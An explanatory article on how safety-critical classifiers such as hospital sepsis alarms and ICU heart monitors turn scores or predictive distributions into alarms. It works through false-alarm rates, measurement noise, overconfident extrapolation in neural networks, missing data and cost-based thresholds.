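# Predictive distributions and point predictions in safety-critical classifiers: effects on alarms and decisions

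## How a classifier's output becomes an alarm

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It is safety-critical when one of the classes is a danger, such as sepsis, a tumour, an obstacle in the road or a harmful request to a chatbot, and its output triggers an alarm or an action. Engineers usually set a threshold, and the alarm goes off when the number the classifier computes for an input reaches it. Alternatively, the program can work out how probable each class is, allowing for measurement noise and the limits of the training data, and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

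On 7 December 2022, two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dysfunctional response to infection that damages the organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system raises an alarm. Every hour, a server pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other conditions from the electronic record. The network uses them to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, a warning appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the measurements that raised the score most. The nurse then picks one of three replies: no infection suspected, treatment or workup in progress, or will notify a doctor immediately.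 The first reply silences the alert for that patient for 8 hours, the other two for 12.

The hospital set the system's alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier tests at that setting, about one alert in five was correct. In its first five months, the system produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses responded to more than half of them by saying they would call a doctor.

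### Four kinds of output

A classifier can report four different things about an input. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all four with the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 0.05 or more.

| Output | This man's result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Biopsy" | How close the case was |
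| One model's score | 0.051 | How far another plausible model would differ |
| Predictive distribution | Cancer 0.047, no cancer 0.953 | How widely the plausible models differ |
| Spread of plausible probabilities | A skewed set of risks, median 0.043, mean 0.047 | A rule for turning many numbers into one action |

The label and the score are both point predictions. The statisticians got the other two outputs by refitting the model many times, each time to a random resample of the training patients, and collecting the risks that the refitted models predicted for this man. The collection is the spread. Its average is the probability of cancer in the predictive distribution, and here it falls below the man's threshold, although the original score was above it. The gap is only 0.004 because the case was deliberately chosen to be close.

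The uncertainty around a predicted risk may or may not matter for a decision. Riley and colleagues cite a head-injury calculator that gives one patient a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693, and every value in that interval is high. A heart-attack model that they built from only 500 patients put one person's risk of dying within 30 days at 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is little help in deciding on treatment. Most published clinical models give only the single estimate, without an interval.

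Neural networks usually do the same. A network contains thousands or billions of adjustable parameters, and a training run ends at one setting of them, here called θ. The score for an input x is then Q(danger | x, θ). Many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, write the averaged version as

P(danger | x) ≈ (1/T) × [Q(danger | x, θ₁) + … + Q(danger | x, θ_T)],

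where θ₁ to θ_T are T plausible settings. The standard deviation of the same T numbers measures the spread. How good either figure is depends on how well the T settings represent the real alternatives.

The last layer of a single network forces its score to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make the score an accurate probability. Scores are calibrated if the probabilities they state match observed frequencies. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, give COMPOSER's threshold for emergency departments as 0.414. If the scores were calibrated, more than 41% of alerts should have been correct, but in the test data 20.1% were. In intensive care the threshold was 0.561 and 38% of alerts were correct. Part of the reason is probably that half of the examples in each training batch came from septic patients,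 whereas fewer than 5% of the hours in the test data did. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alarm used at hundreds of American hospitals, produces a score from 0 to 100 that is not presented as a probability. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another.

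The score also depends on modelling choices unrelated to the patient. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. For one patient, the models gave probabilities of 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, on both sides of the study's 0.02 threshold. Two of the five models were poorly calibrated, which accounts for the extremes. The middle three probabilities came from models that separated patients with and without clots equally well, but they still fall on both sides of the threshold.

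### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no dangerous event is present, and a missed event is a dangerous event that triggers no alarm. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous events that trigger an alarm, and specificity is the share of non-events that do not. Both measures assume we know whether the event occurred, which a nurse looking at an alert does not. The nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which can be very low even when sensitivity and specificity are both high.

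Take 1,000 patients of whom 10 have the condition, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Condition absent | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of 108 alarms, 9 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

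where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The formula also shows which improvements would help. Perfect sensitivity would add one true alarm and raise the figure only to 9%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10 and lift it to 48%. Using the original classifier on a group in which 10% of patients have the condition would bring it to 50% with no improvement in the classifier at all.

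The same arithmetic applies to real patient data. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the Epic model silently on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%, but the positive predictive value was only 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one.

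Some false alarms are still useful to nurses. Shashikumar and colleagues found that in roughly half of COMPOSER's false alarms, the patient had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as a suspected infection without organ failure or a need for mechanical ventilation. Whether an alarm counts as false depends on how narrowly the hospital defines the event.

### Scoring the same patient again and again

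The table assumes that each patient gets one score, but hospital systems produce a new one every hour, or every 15 minutes in the case of the Epic model. Suppose the classifier scores the 990 patients without the condition every hour for a day, with 90% specificity each time. The expected number of false alarms rises from 99 to 990 × 24 × 0.1 = 2,376. If the errors were independent from one hour to the next, only about 8% of these patients (0.9^24) would have no false alarms that day. In practice, an odd blood result that sets off the alarm at noon will probably set it off again at one o'clock, so the false alarms fall on fewer patients, although the expected total is still 2,376.

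Repeating the prediction also lowers the share of predictions that are followed by the event. A patient who develops sepsis on Thursday counts as a case in a per-patient table, but an alarm on Monday for sepsis in the next few hours is false. When Tuttle and colleagues checked the predictions hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. Wong and colleagues found a similar drop across 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of the predictions above the threshold came within four hours of its onset. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this model.

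Which count matters depends on what the alarm is for. If it puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-patient figure is reasonable. If each alarm calls someone to the bedside, the hourly figure is closer to what staff experience. Shashikumar and colleagues report the hourly figure as false alarms per patient-hour, the number of false alarms divided by the number of hourly time points across all patients. A rate of 0.025 means one false alarm every two hours in a 20-bed unit. COMPOSER's rate in its emergency-department test was 0.042, or about 20 false alarms a day in a unit of that size.

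Hospitals suppress some of these alarms before anyone sees them. In San Diego, the alert appears only when a nurse has the chart open, and it is turned off once sepsis treatment has begun and for hours after each reply. These rules help explain why two departments with about 100,000 visits a year between them had only 235 alerts a month. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alarm, the probability that the model ranked a patient about to develop sepsis above one who was not fell from 62% to 53%, where 50% is chance. They suspect that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed later, correct ones.

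### Random outcomes and disagreeing models

Even a perfect model would produce some false alarms. Suppose 100 patients have identical measurements, each has a 10% chance of sepsis, and the model predicts exactly 10%. About ten will develop sepsis, so if the system raises an alarm for all 100, about ninety alarms will be false. No amount of further training on the same measurements would reveal which ones. The remaining uncertainty about who will develop sepsis is called outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty.

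Model disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty, puts the patient's probability itself in doubt, because several models fit the evidence but give different answers. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured it in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They fitted each of 594 model recipes to 100 random samples of patients, then applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. The recipes differed in the type of model, in how they defined tumour size and handled missing blood tests, and in whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. Overall performance was high and hardly varied with the size of the training samples. But even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 in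 one case. At a threshold of 0.1, an average of 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side from the majority.

More training data reduced only part of this disagreement. When the researchers kept the recipe fixed and varied only the sample, increasing the number of training patients from 400 to 10,000 shrank the average range from 0.22 to 0.04 and the dissenting share from 6% to 1%. When they also varied the recipe, the dissenting share fell only from 12% to 11%. Reducing the remaining disagreement requires a different kind of data, such as standardised measurements or patients from the hospital that will use the model. The range of 0.39 may also be too wide for a doctor in Leuven, who would have reason to discount the two-thirds of models trained on patients from other countries. Barreñada and colleagues think they more likely understated the problem, partly because every model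 used the same six measurements.

A predictive distribution includes both kinds of uncertainty but does not separate them. Senge, Bösner and colleagues, in *Reliable Classification*, make the point with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other could have any bias at all, each equally likely. The predictive distribution is the same for both, one half heads and one half tails. The difference appears only in the spread. If p is the probability of heads, and p̄ its average over the plausible values, the total variance of the next toss splits exactly:

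p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The term on the left is 0.25 for both coins. For the fair coin, all of it is outcome randomness. For the unknown coin, 0.167 is outcome randomness and 0.083 is uncertainty about p, which further tosses would remove. If a single toss lands heads, the estimated probability of heads rises to two-thirds for the unknown coin but stays at one half for the fair coin. Someone who must bet now can treat the coins alike, but the difference matters to someone who can toss first, just as it does to a doctor who can order another test before deciding.

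Simeone (2026) observes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that point predictions are rarely the end goal, since a detector has to trigger an alarm. With two classes, a predictive distribution also reduces to one number, which a hospital can compare with a threshold as it would a score. Changing the source of that number takes computing time and effort, and the alarm will often be the same. When does replacing a thresholded point prediction with a predictive distribution lead to better decisions?

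## Why noisy and unfamiliar inputs cause false alarms

A noisy measurement differs from the true value by a random amount, so a harmless input sometimes crosses the alarm threshold. An unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input resembles nothing in the training data, but the classifier still applies its formula to it, which can also cause a false alarm.

### Measurement noise

Suppose a sensor's readings in healthy people are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm sounds at 3. If the sensor is exact, 0.135% of healthy readings cross the threshold. With one independent check a minute, or 1,440 a day, each healthy person sets off about 2 false alarms a day.

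Now suppose the sensor adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The variances add, so the readings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The threshold is now only 3/1.41 = 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.7% of healthy readings cross it. The same person sets off about 24 false alarms a day with no change in their health. The increase is this large because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution. With a threshold of 1, the same noise would raise the share of readings above it only from 16% to 24%.

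A single noisy reading above the threshold of 3 can be weak evidence that the true value is above it. Suppose the sensor reports 3.2 for a healthy person. True values in healthy people and the sensor's errors both vary around 0 with a variance of 1, so by Bayes' rule the best estimate of the true value is halfway between 0 and the reading, at 1.6. The variance around that estimate is 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. The threshold is therefore 1.98 standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the true value exceeds it is only 2.4%.

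Now suppose that 1% of the hospital's patients are ill, and that ill patients' true values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The odds of illness are the prior odds, 1 to 99, multiplied by how many times more likely the reading is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. For a reading of 3.2 from an exact sensor, that ratio is about 121 and the probability of illness is 55%. For the same reading from the noisy sensor, the ratio is 11 and the probability is 10%.

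A classifier can learn the lower figure if its training data contain the same noise, because about one in ten past patients with a reading near 3.2 would have been ill. Problems arise when the noise varies, for example when engineers train the classifier on good sensors and install it on worse ones, or when one patient lies still while another keeps moving. A classifier that receives only the reading must give a clean 3.2 and a noisy 3.2 the same score.

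Raising the threshold to 4.24 would bring the noisy sensor back to 2 false alarms a day, but it would then miss 57% of the readings from ill patients. Averaging several readings works better if the true value holds steady while they are taken. Averaging four readings at each check, with the threshold still at 3, cuts false alarms from 24 to about 5 a day. This only works if the four errors are independent, which they won't be if the patient is moving throughout.

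### How a classifier extrapolates

In the example, noise produces misleading readings that are still within the usual range. A reading of 12 would be far outside the range for both healthy and ill patients, so a loose cable or a unit error would be a much more likely explanation than illness.

For the exact sensor, Bayes' rule gives a raw score of 4x − 12.6, where x is the reading. This score is the logarithm of the odds of illness, and the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it into a probability. A classifier trained on enough patients would learn roughly the same formula for the score.

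| Reading | Raw score | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −60.6 | Almost exactly 0 |
| 0 | −12.6 | 0.000003 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 0.99999 |
| 12 | 35.4 | Almost exactly 1 |

The formula is right within the range of readings seen in patients. No data support it outside that range, but the score still rises by 4 for every unit of the reading. The squashing function converts a score of 5 to a 99.3% probability that the patient is ill, and each further point cuts the probability that the patient is healthy by almost two-thirds. At a reading of 12, the classifier puts the chance that the patient is healthy at less than one in a quadrillion, and it has no third option for a broken sensor.

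Neural networks can draw far more complicated boundaries, but many of them extrapolate in the same way. The commonest building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The argument for a network of such units goes as follows:

1. Each unit's response consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within a region, each class's score is a straight-line function of the input.
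2. There are finitely many regions, so some of them must extend to infinity. An input that moves steadily outwards eventually enters one of these and never leaves it.
3. From then on, every class's score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit.
4. The last step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the gaps between them. As the gaps grow, the leading class's probability approaches 1.

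Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this as a theorem. Write the scores in region l as f(x) = V_l x + a_l, where each row of the matrix V_l holds the rates of change for one class. If no V_l has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k for which

e^(f_k(αx)) / [e^(f_1(αx)) + … + e^(f_K(αx))] → 1 as α → ∞,

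where K is the number of classes and α is the factor that multiplies the input.

The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear units, including the convolutional networks used for images. The condition on the rows rules out ties, in which two classes' scores grow at exactly the same rate. Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network was very unlikely to violate this condition. A more serious restriction is that the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

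Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images before a network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. The resulting images were too bright to be valid pictures, but after the researchers cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Real pictures of unfamiliar things had a milder effect. The object network gave its top class 80% confidence on average for photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% for the objects it was meant to recognise.

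Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate a network, doesn't help because a larger α cancels it out. The team also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. For the object network, this cut the average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. The overconfidence still returned further out, at a median factor of 45. An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids the problem because its scores shrink with distance from the training examples.

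### What later work changed

The theorem applies when every input is multiplied by the same factor, which rarely happens in practice. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, proved that the result also holds when only some inputs grow, such as the date. They trained a ReLU network on brain scans from 2005 to 2008 to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or demented. On other scans from that period, the network's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 0.10. It was 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on the latest scans, though these test sets are small, with 92 and 11 scans respectively. The error rose because accuracy fell sharply while the network stayed confident.

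Many newer networks use smooth units instead of ReLUs, and GELU is one of the most common. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. Although a GELU levels off on one side, the outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks kept growing along straight lines in both directions outside that range. These networks predicted quantities, not classes, but a classifier score that grew this way would also end up near certainty after squashing. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, averaging over plausible settings of a ReLU network keeps the probability far from the training data below a limit less than 1.

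The main challenge to this picture comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets, using inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions generally became less confident and moved towards a constant, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. In the networks they examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so constants stored in the network largely determined the output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool the network.

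Rocha and colleagues think both findings are right in their own settings. Growing scores are typical of networks with few inputs and nothing to limit their internal values. The drift to a constant appears in networks with thousands of inputs, such as pixels, and layers that rescale the internal values. The two lines of work also used different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues made inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed their content, for example by rotating a digit. A hospital model with a few dozen measurements could plausibly show either behavior, so its developers would have to test it.

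Extrapolation can also be correct. A very high lactate level is a worse sign than a high one, so a score that keeps rising beyond the training range may be right. But the training data can't be used to check this, and the classifier's output looks the same whether the extrapolation is right or wrong.

### Missing values and changed habits

In hospitals, unfamiliar inputs come more often from missing data than from readings as odd as 12. A network needs a number for every input, so software fills each gap with a typical value or the last one recorded, and may also add an indicator that the value was missing.

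Gaps in patient records are rarely random. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) distinguishes results that are missing for unknown reasons, such as an ordered test whose result never reached the record, from measurements that staff skipped because they thought them unnecessary. The second kind of gap is informative because staff measure the sickest patients most often. A model can use this information, but only while staff keep the same habits.

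Suppose that doctors order a blood test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and that 20 of these 100 have sepsis, compared with 9 of the other 900. A model that used only whether a test was ordered would give tested patients a risk of 20% and untested patients 1%. With an alarm threshold of 10%, it would raise 100 alarms, 80 of them false. If the hospital then started testing everyone on arrival, the model would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, and 971 of its 1,000 alarms would be false. A real model would also use the test results, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

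Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data met in use. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) gives the example of a sudden change in clerical practice that alters the recorded data even though the patients are as healthy as before. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) similarly notes that a model can fail when staff change when they take measurements and which ones they record, even if the patients and their outcomes stay the same. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that gaps can also reflect unequal access to tests. The resulting errors may then fall more heavily on some groups of patients.

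### An audit of intensive-care alarms

Measuring how often alarms in real use are false requires checking them one by one. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) did this for heart monitors at the University of California San Francisco in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They stored every signal and alarm from all 461 patients treated in five adult intensive care units in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days, most of them silent text messages. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day.

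Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six types, all for abnormal heart rhythms. The largest group was for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which patients tolerate well and doesn't need treatment. The nurses could see seven leads, which are different views of the heart's electrical activity, and often blood pressure and oxygen signals. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the blood pressure was still pulsing, for example, the alarm was false. In a sample of 300 alarms that two nurses judged separately, they agreed on 95%.

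| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast run of abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (slower run of abnormal beats) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
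| All | 12,671 | 88.8% |

One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. But even if all of those were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms must have been false too.

Noise explains less of this than one might expect, since the nurses rated the signal as poor in only 9% of false alarms. That figure probably understates the role of noise, because Drew and colleagues thought that many false alarms came from a brief movement in an otherwise clean recording. In one case, six leads showed what looked like a dangerous rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and they suspected that the patient was brushing their teeth.

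Other false alarms came from patients whose heart signals differed from those the monitor was designed to read. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a conduction fault that made each heartbeat look small in six of the leads, so the monitor missed some beats. In other patients, a similar fault or a pacemaker widened normal heartbeats so that they resembled abnormal ones. The monitors had a setting for pacemakers, but staff had turned it on for only a third of the patients who needed it. These signals were unfamiliar inputs in a sense, but the monitors used fixed definitions, such as six or more fast abnormal beats in a row, so the audit doesn't test the theorem about neural networks.

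The researchers checked some of the false alarms for a visible heartbeat and found one in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. A monitor that combined all seven leads could have avoided many of these alarms, for the same reason that averaging four readings from the noisy sensor helps.

The audit covers a single hospital and one make of monitor, and published rates vary widely. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* says that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms call for any intervention, but *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which only 15.3% of alarms were false. The second figure appears to cover alarms of every kind, including simple ones for a heart rate above a set limit, which are correct whenever the measurement is. Alarms can also be correct and still need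 no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, of which 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would justify treatment. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, with one every 30 seconds in the two busier ones.

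### Confident silence

The mechanisms behind false alarms also cause classifiers to miss dangerous events, and an audit of alarms can't reveal these misses. Noise lowers some readings and raises others. With a threshold of 3, 16% of the readings from ill patients fall below the threshold with the exact sensor, compared with 24% with the noisy sensor.

Extrapolation can also suppress an alarm. If a disconnected cable produces a reading of −12, the formula 4x − 12.6 makes the probability of illness practically zero, however ill the patient is. The theorem guarantees that one class will approach certainty, but that class may well be "no danger".

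A drift towards the training average can also silence an alarm. If 3% of the training patients had sepsis, the predicted risk for a very unfamiliar patient would drift towards 3%, well below an alarm threshold of 10%. Developers can unintentionally reverse this effect by balancing the training data so that half of the examples come from septic patients, as COMPOSER's developers did. The risk would then drift towards roughly 50%, and the same patient would set off the alarm. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift more dangerous in one respect than a runaway score, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling number.

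Missing data can have the same effect. In the blood test example, suppose a computer fault stops the orders from reaching the record. All 1,000 patients then get a risk of 1%, no alarm sounds, and the system misses all 29 cases of sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues warn of a subtler version, in which a patient without obvious symptoms gets a low score because many measurements are missing, and the low score reassures the staff.

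When interference on the heart signal persisted, the San Francisco monitors stopped checking for dangerous rhythms, which left the patient unprotected, but they also sounded a continuous tone to alert the staff. A classifier that outputs only a score gives no such warning, so a nurse who sees a risk of 1% cannot tell whether it is based on a full set of normal results or on almost no results.

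## Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

To turn a probability into a decision, a hospital also has to say how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed event costs 90, a false alarm costs 10, and a correct decision costs nothing. The units could stand for money, staff time or harm to patients.

| | Event present | Event absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 | 10 |
| No alarm | 90 | 0 |

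The expected cost of an action is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If p is the probability of the event, raising the alarm has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) and staying silent has an expected cost of 90p. The alarm is cheaper when 10(1 − p) is less than 90p, which happens when p is above 0.1. Writing C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a missed event, the same steps give the general rule:

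raise the alarm if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 9 and 1 would give the same threshold as 90 and 10. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. Many classifiers use it anyway, because, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out, standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which counts every error the same. Here is what that habit costs for five patients:

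| Probability of event | Expected cost of alarm | Expected cost of silence | Cost with threshold 0.1 | Cost with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.08 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.15 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.30 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 54.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 28.5 | 53.5 |

The 0.5 threshold nearly doubles the expected cost, mostly because it raises no alarm for the patient at 0.30. That patient probably doesn't have the condition, but an alarm is still the better choice. With these costs, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost therefore adds some false alarms, so the rule doesn't necessarily reduce them.

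Other costs push the threshold above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to deciding whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of offers to patients or remove it from that order. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in the order costs twice as much as wrongly removing it, so a kidney stays only if the probability that it should stay is at least two-thirds.

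### Which cost tables make sense

Correct alarms usually cost something too. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give an example with ovarian tumours, in which each cost is roughly the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding a cancer therefore saves 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. In full,

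threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)],

where C_TP is the cost of a correct alarm and C_TN the cost of correctly staying silent.

Elkan sets two conditions for a reasonable cost table. A false alarm must cost more than correct silence, and a missed event must cost more than a correct alarm. If only the first condition fails, the best policy is to raise the alarm for everyone. If only the second fails, the best policy is never to raise it. A hospital with no useful treatment for a disease is in this second situation, however accurate its classifier is. In larger tables too, an action is never needed if another action costs no more whatever the truth is.

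Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, and gives a set of German loan data as an example. In its cost table, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. But a refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both entries for refusal should be equal. If they are set to zero, lending to someone who repays has a cost of −1. The mistake distorts the bank's totals but doesn't change which loans it should refuse, because with either table refusal has the lower expected cost when the probability of default is above one-sixth.

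Counting the same harm twice is a worse error. A hospital does this if it records a caught event as a saving of 90 and a missed one as a loss of 90. Its threshold then falls from 0.1 to 10/190, or about 0.05.

### A well-tuned cut-off can make the same decisions

The strongest objection to using probabilities is that hospitals don't need them. Engineers can take any score, try every cut-off on past patients, and keep the cut-off with the lowest total cost.

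Suppose the score is s = g(p), where g always increases with p. Then s is above g(0.1) exactly when p is above 0.1, so a cut-off at g(0.1) raises the same alarms as the expected-cost rule. For example, if the score were the square of the true probability, the cut-off would be 0.01. COMPOSER's scores are far too high to be read as probabilities of sepsis, but this alone doesn't make its alerts any worse.

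Even the ranking doesn't have to be perfect, as long as every case whose true probability is above the threshold scores higher than every case below it. Elkan recommends tuning the cut-off for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each piece of evidence as independent. They usually rank cases correctly, but their probabilities tend to be too extreme, so a tuned cut-off would work better than an untested threshold of 0.1 on those probabilities.

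With two classes, two actions, constant costs and a correct ranking, a predictive distribution has no advantage over a well-tuned score. But tuning needs enough past cases, and Wynants and colleagues note that the best threshold in one sample may not be the best in another. The threshold also has to be retuned when conditions change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the costs or the share of positive cases change.

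Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of septic and non-septic patients, then used where 3% of patients have sepsis. By Bayes' rule, a true risk of 10% there corresponds to a score of 0.78, so tuning would find that cut-off. If an outbreak doubled the share of septic patients to 6%, the right cut-off would fall to 0.64. A hospital that kept 0.78 would not act until the true risk reached 19%. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, which assumes that patients within each group, septic and non-septic, look the same as before.

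Another way to avoid explicit probabilities is to build the costs into training by penalising missed events more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted 99 times as heavily as other classes, and compared it with ordinary training followed by a mathematical adjustment for the same weights. Over five runs, ordinary training with the adjustment gave a weighted loss 7% lower on average, even though the networks trained with weights had been trained to minimise that loss. The choice of class improved less. A measure of its value to the user rose by 6% for pneumonia, but did not rise for two of the other three chest conditions tested.

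Their explanation is that, under heavy weights, training does little to teach the network fine distinctions. With two classes and a weight of 99 on one of them, the best output is 0.92 when that class's true probability is 0.1, and 0.99 when it is 0.5. True probabilities from 0.1 to 1 therefore all map to the top tenth of the scale. In 2001, Elkan used a different argument to reach similar advice, recommending training on the data as they are and then working out the decision from the probabilities and the costs.

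### Two sensors and one cut-off

The equivalence fails when the score ranks cases in the wrong order, as can happen with the noisy sensor from the previous section. True values in the population vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the dangerous event is now a true value above 3. Suppose the hospital has two kinds of sensor, one with a random error of standard deviation 1 and a better one with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the same costs as before, the alarm should sound when the chance that the true value exceeds 3 is above 10%.

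If u is the standard deviation of the error, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The best estimate of the true value is the reading divided by 1 + u². This is half the reading for the noisy sensor and 96% of it for the better one.
2. The standard deviation around that estimate is u/√(1 + u²), or 0.71 for the noisy sensor and 0.196 for the better one.
3. A normal distribution has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The alarm should therefore sound once the estimate reaches 3 − 1.28 × 0.71 = 2.09 for the noisy sensor, and 3 − 1.28 × 0.196 = 2.75 for the better one.
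4. Converting these back into readings gives cut-offs of about 4.19 and 2.86.

No single cut-off serves both sensors:

| Reading | Chance of danger, better sensor | Chance of danger, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.86 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 3.9% |
| 4.19 | Almost 100% | 10% |

A reading of 3.0 from the better sensor means a 28% chance of danger, but a reading of 3.5 from the noisy one means only a 3.9% chance. A cut-off based on readings alone cannot trigger an alarm for the first patient without also triggering one for the second, who is safer.

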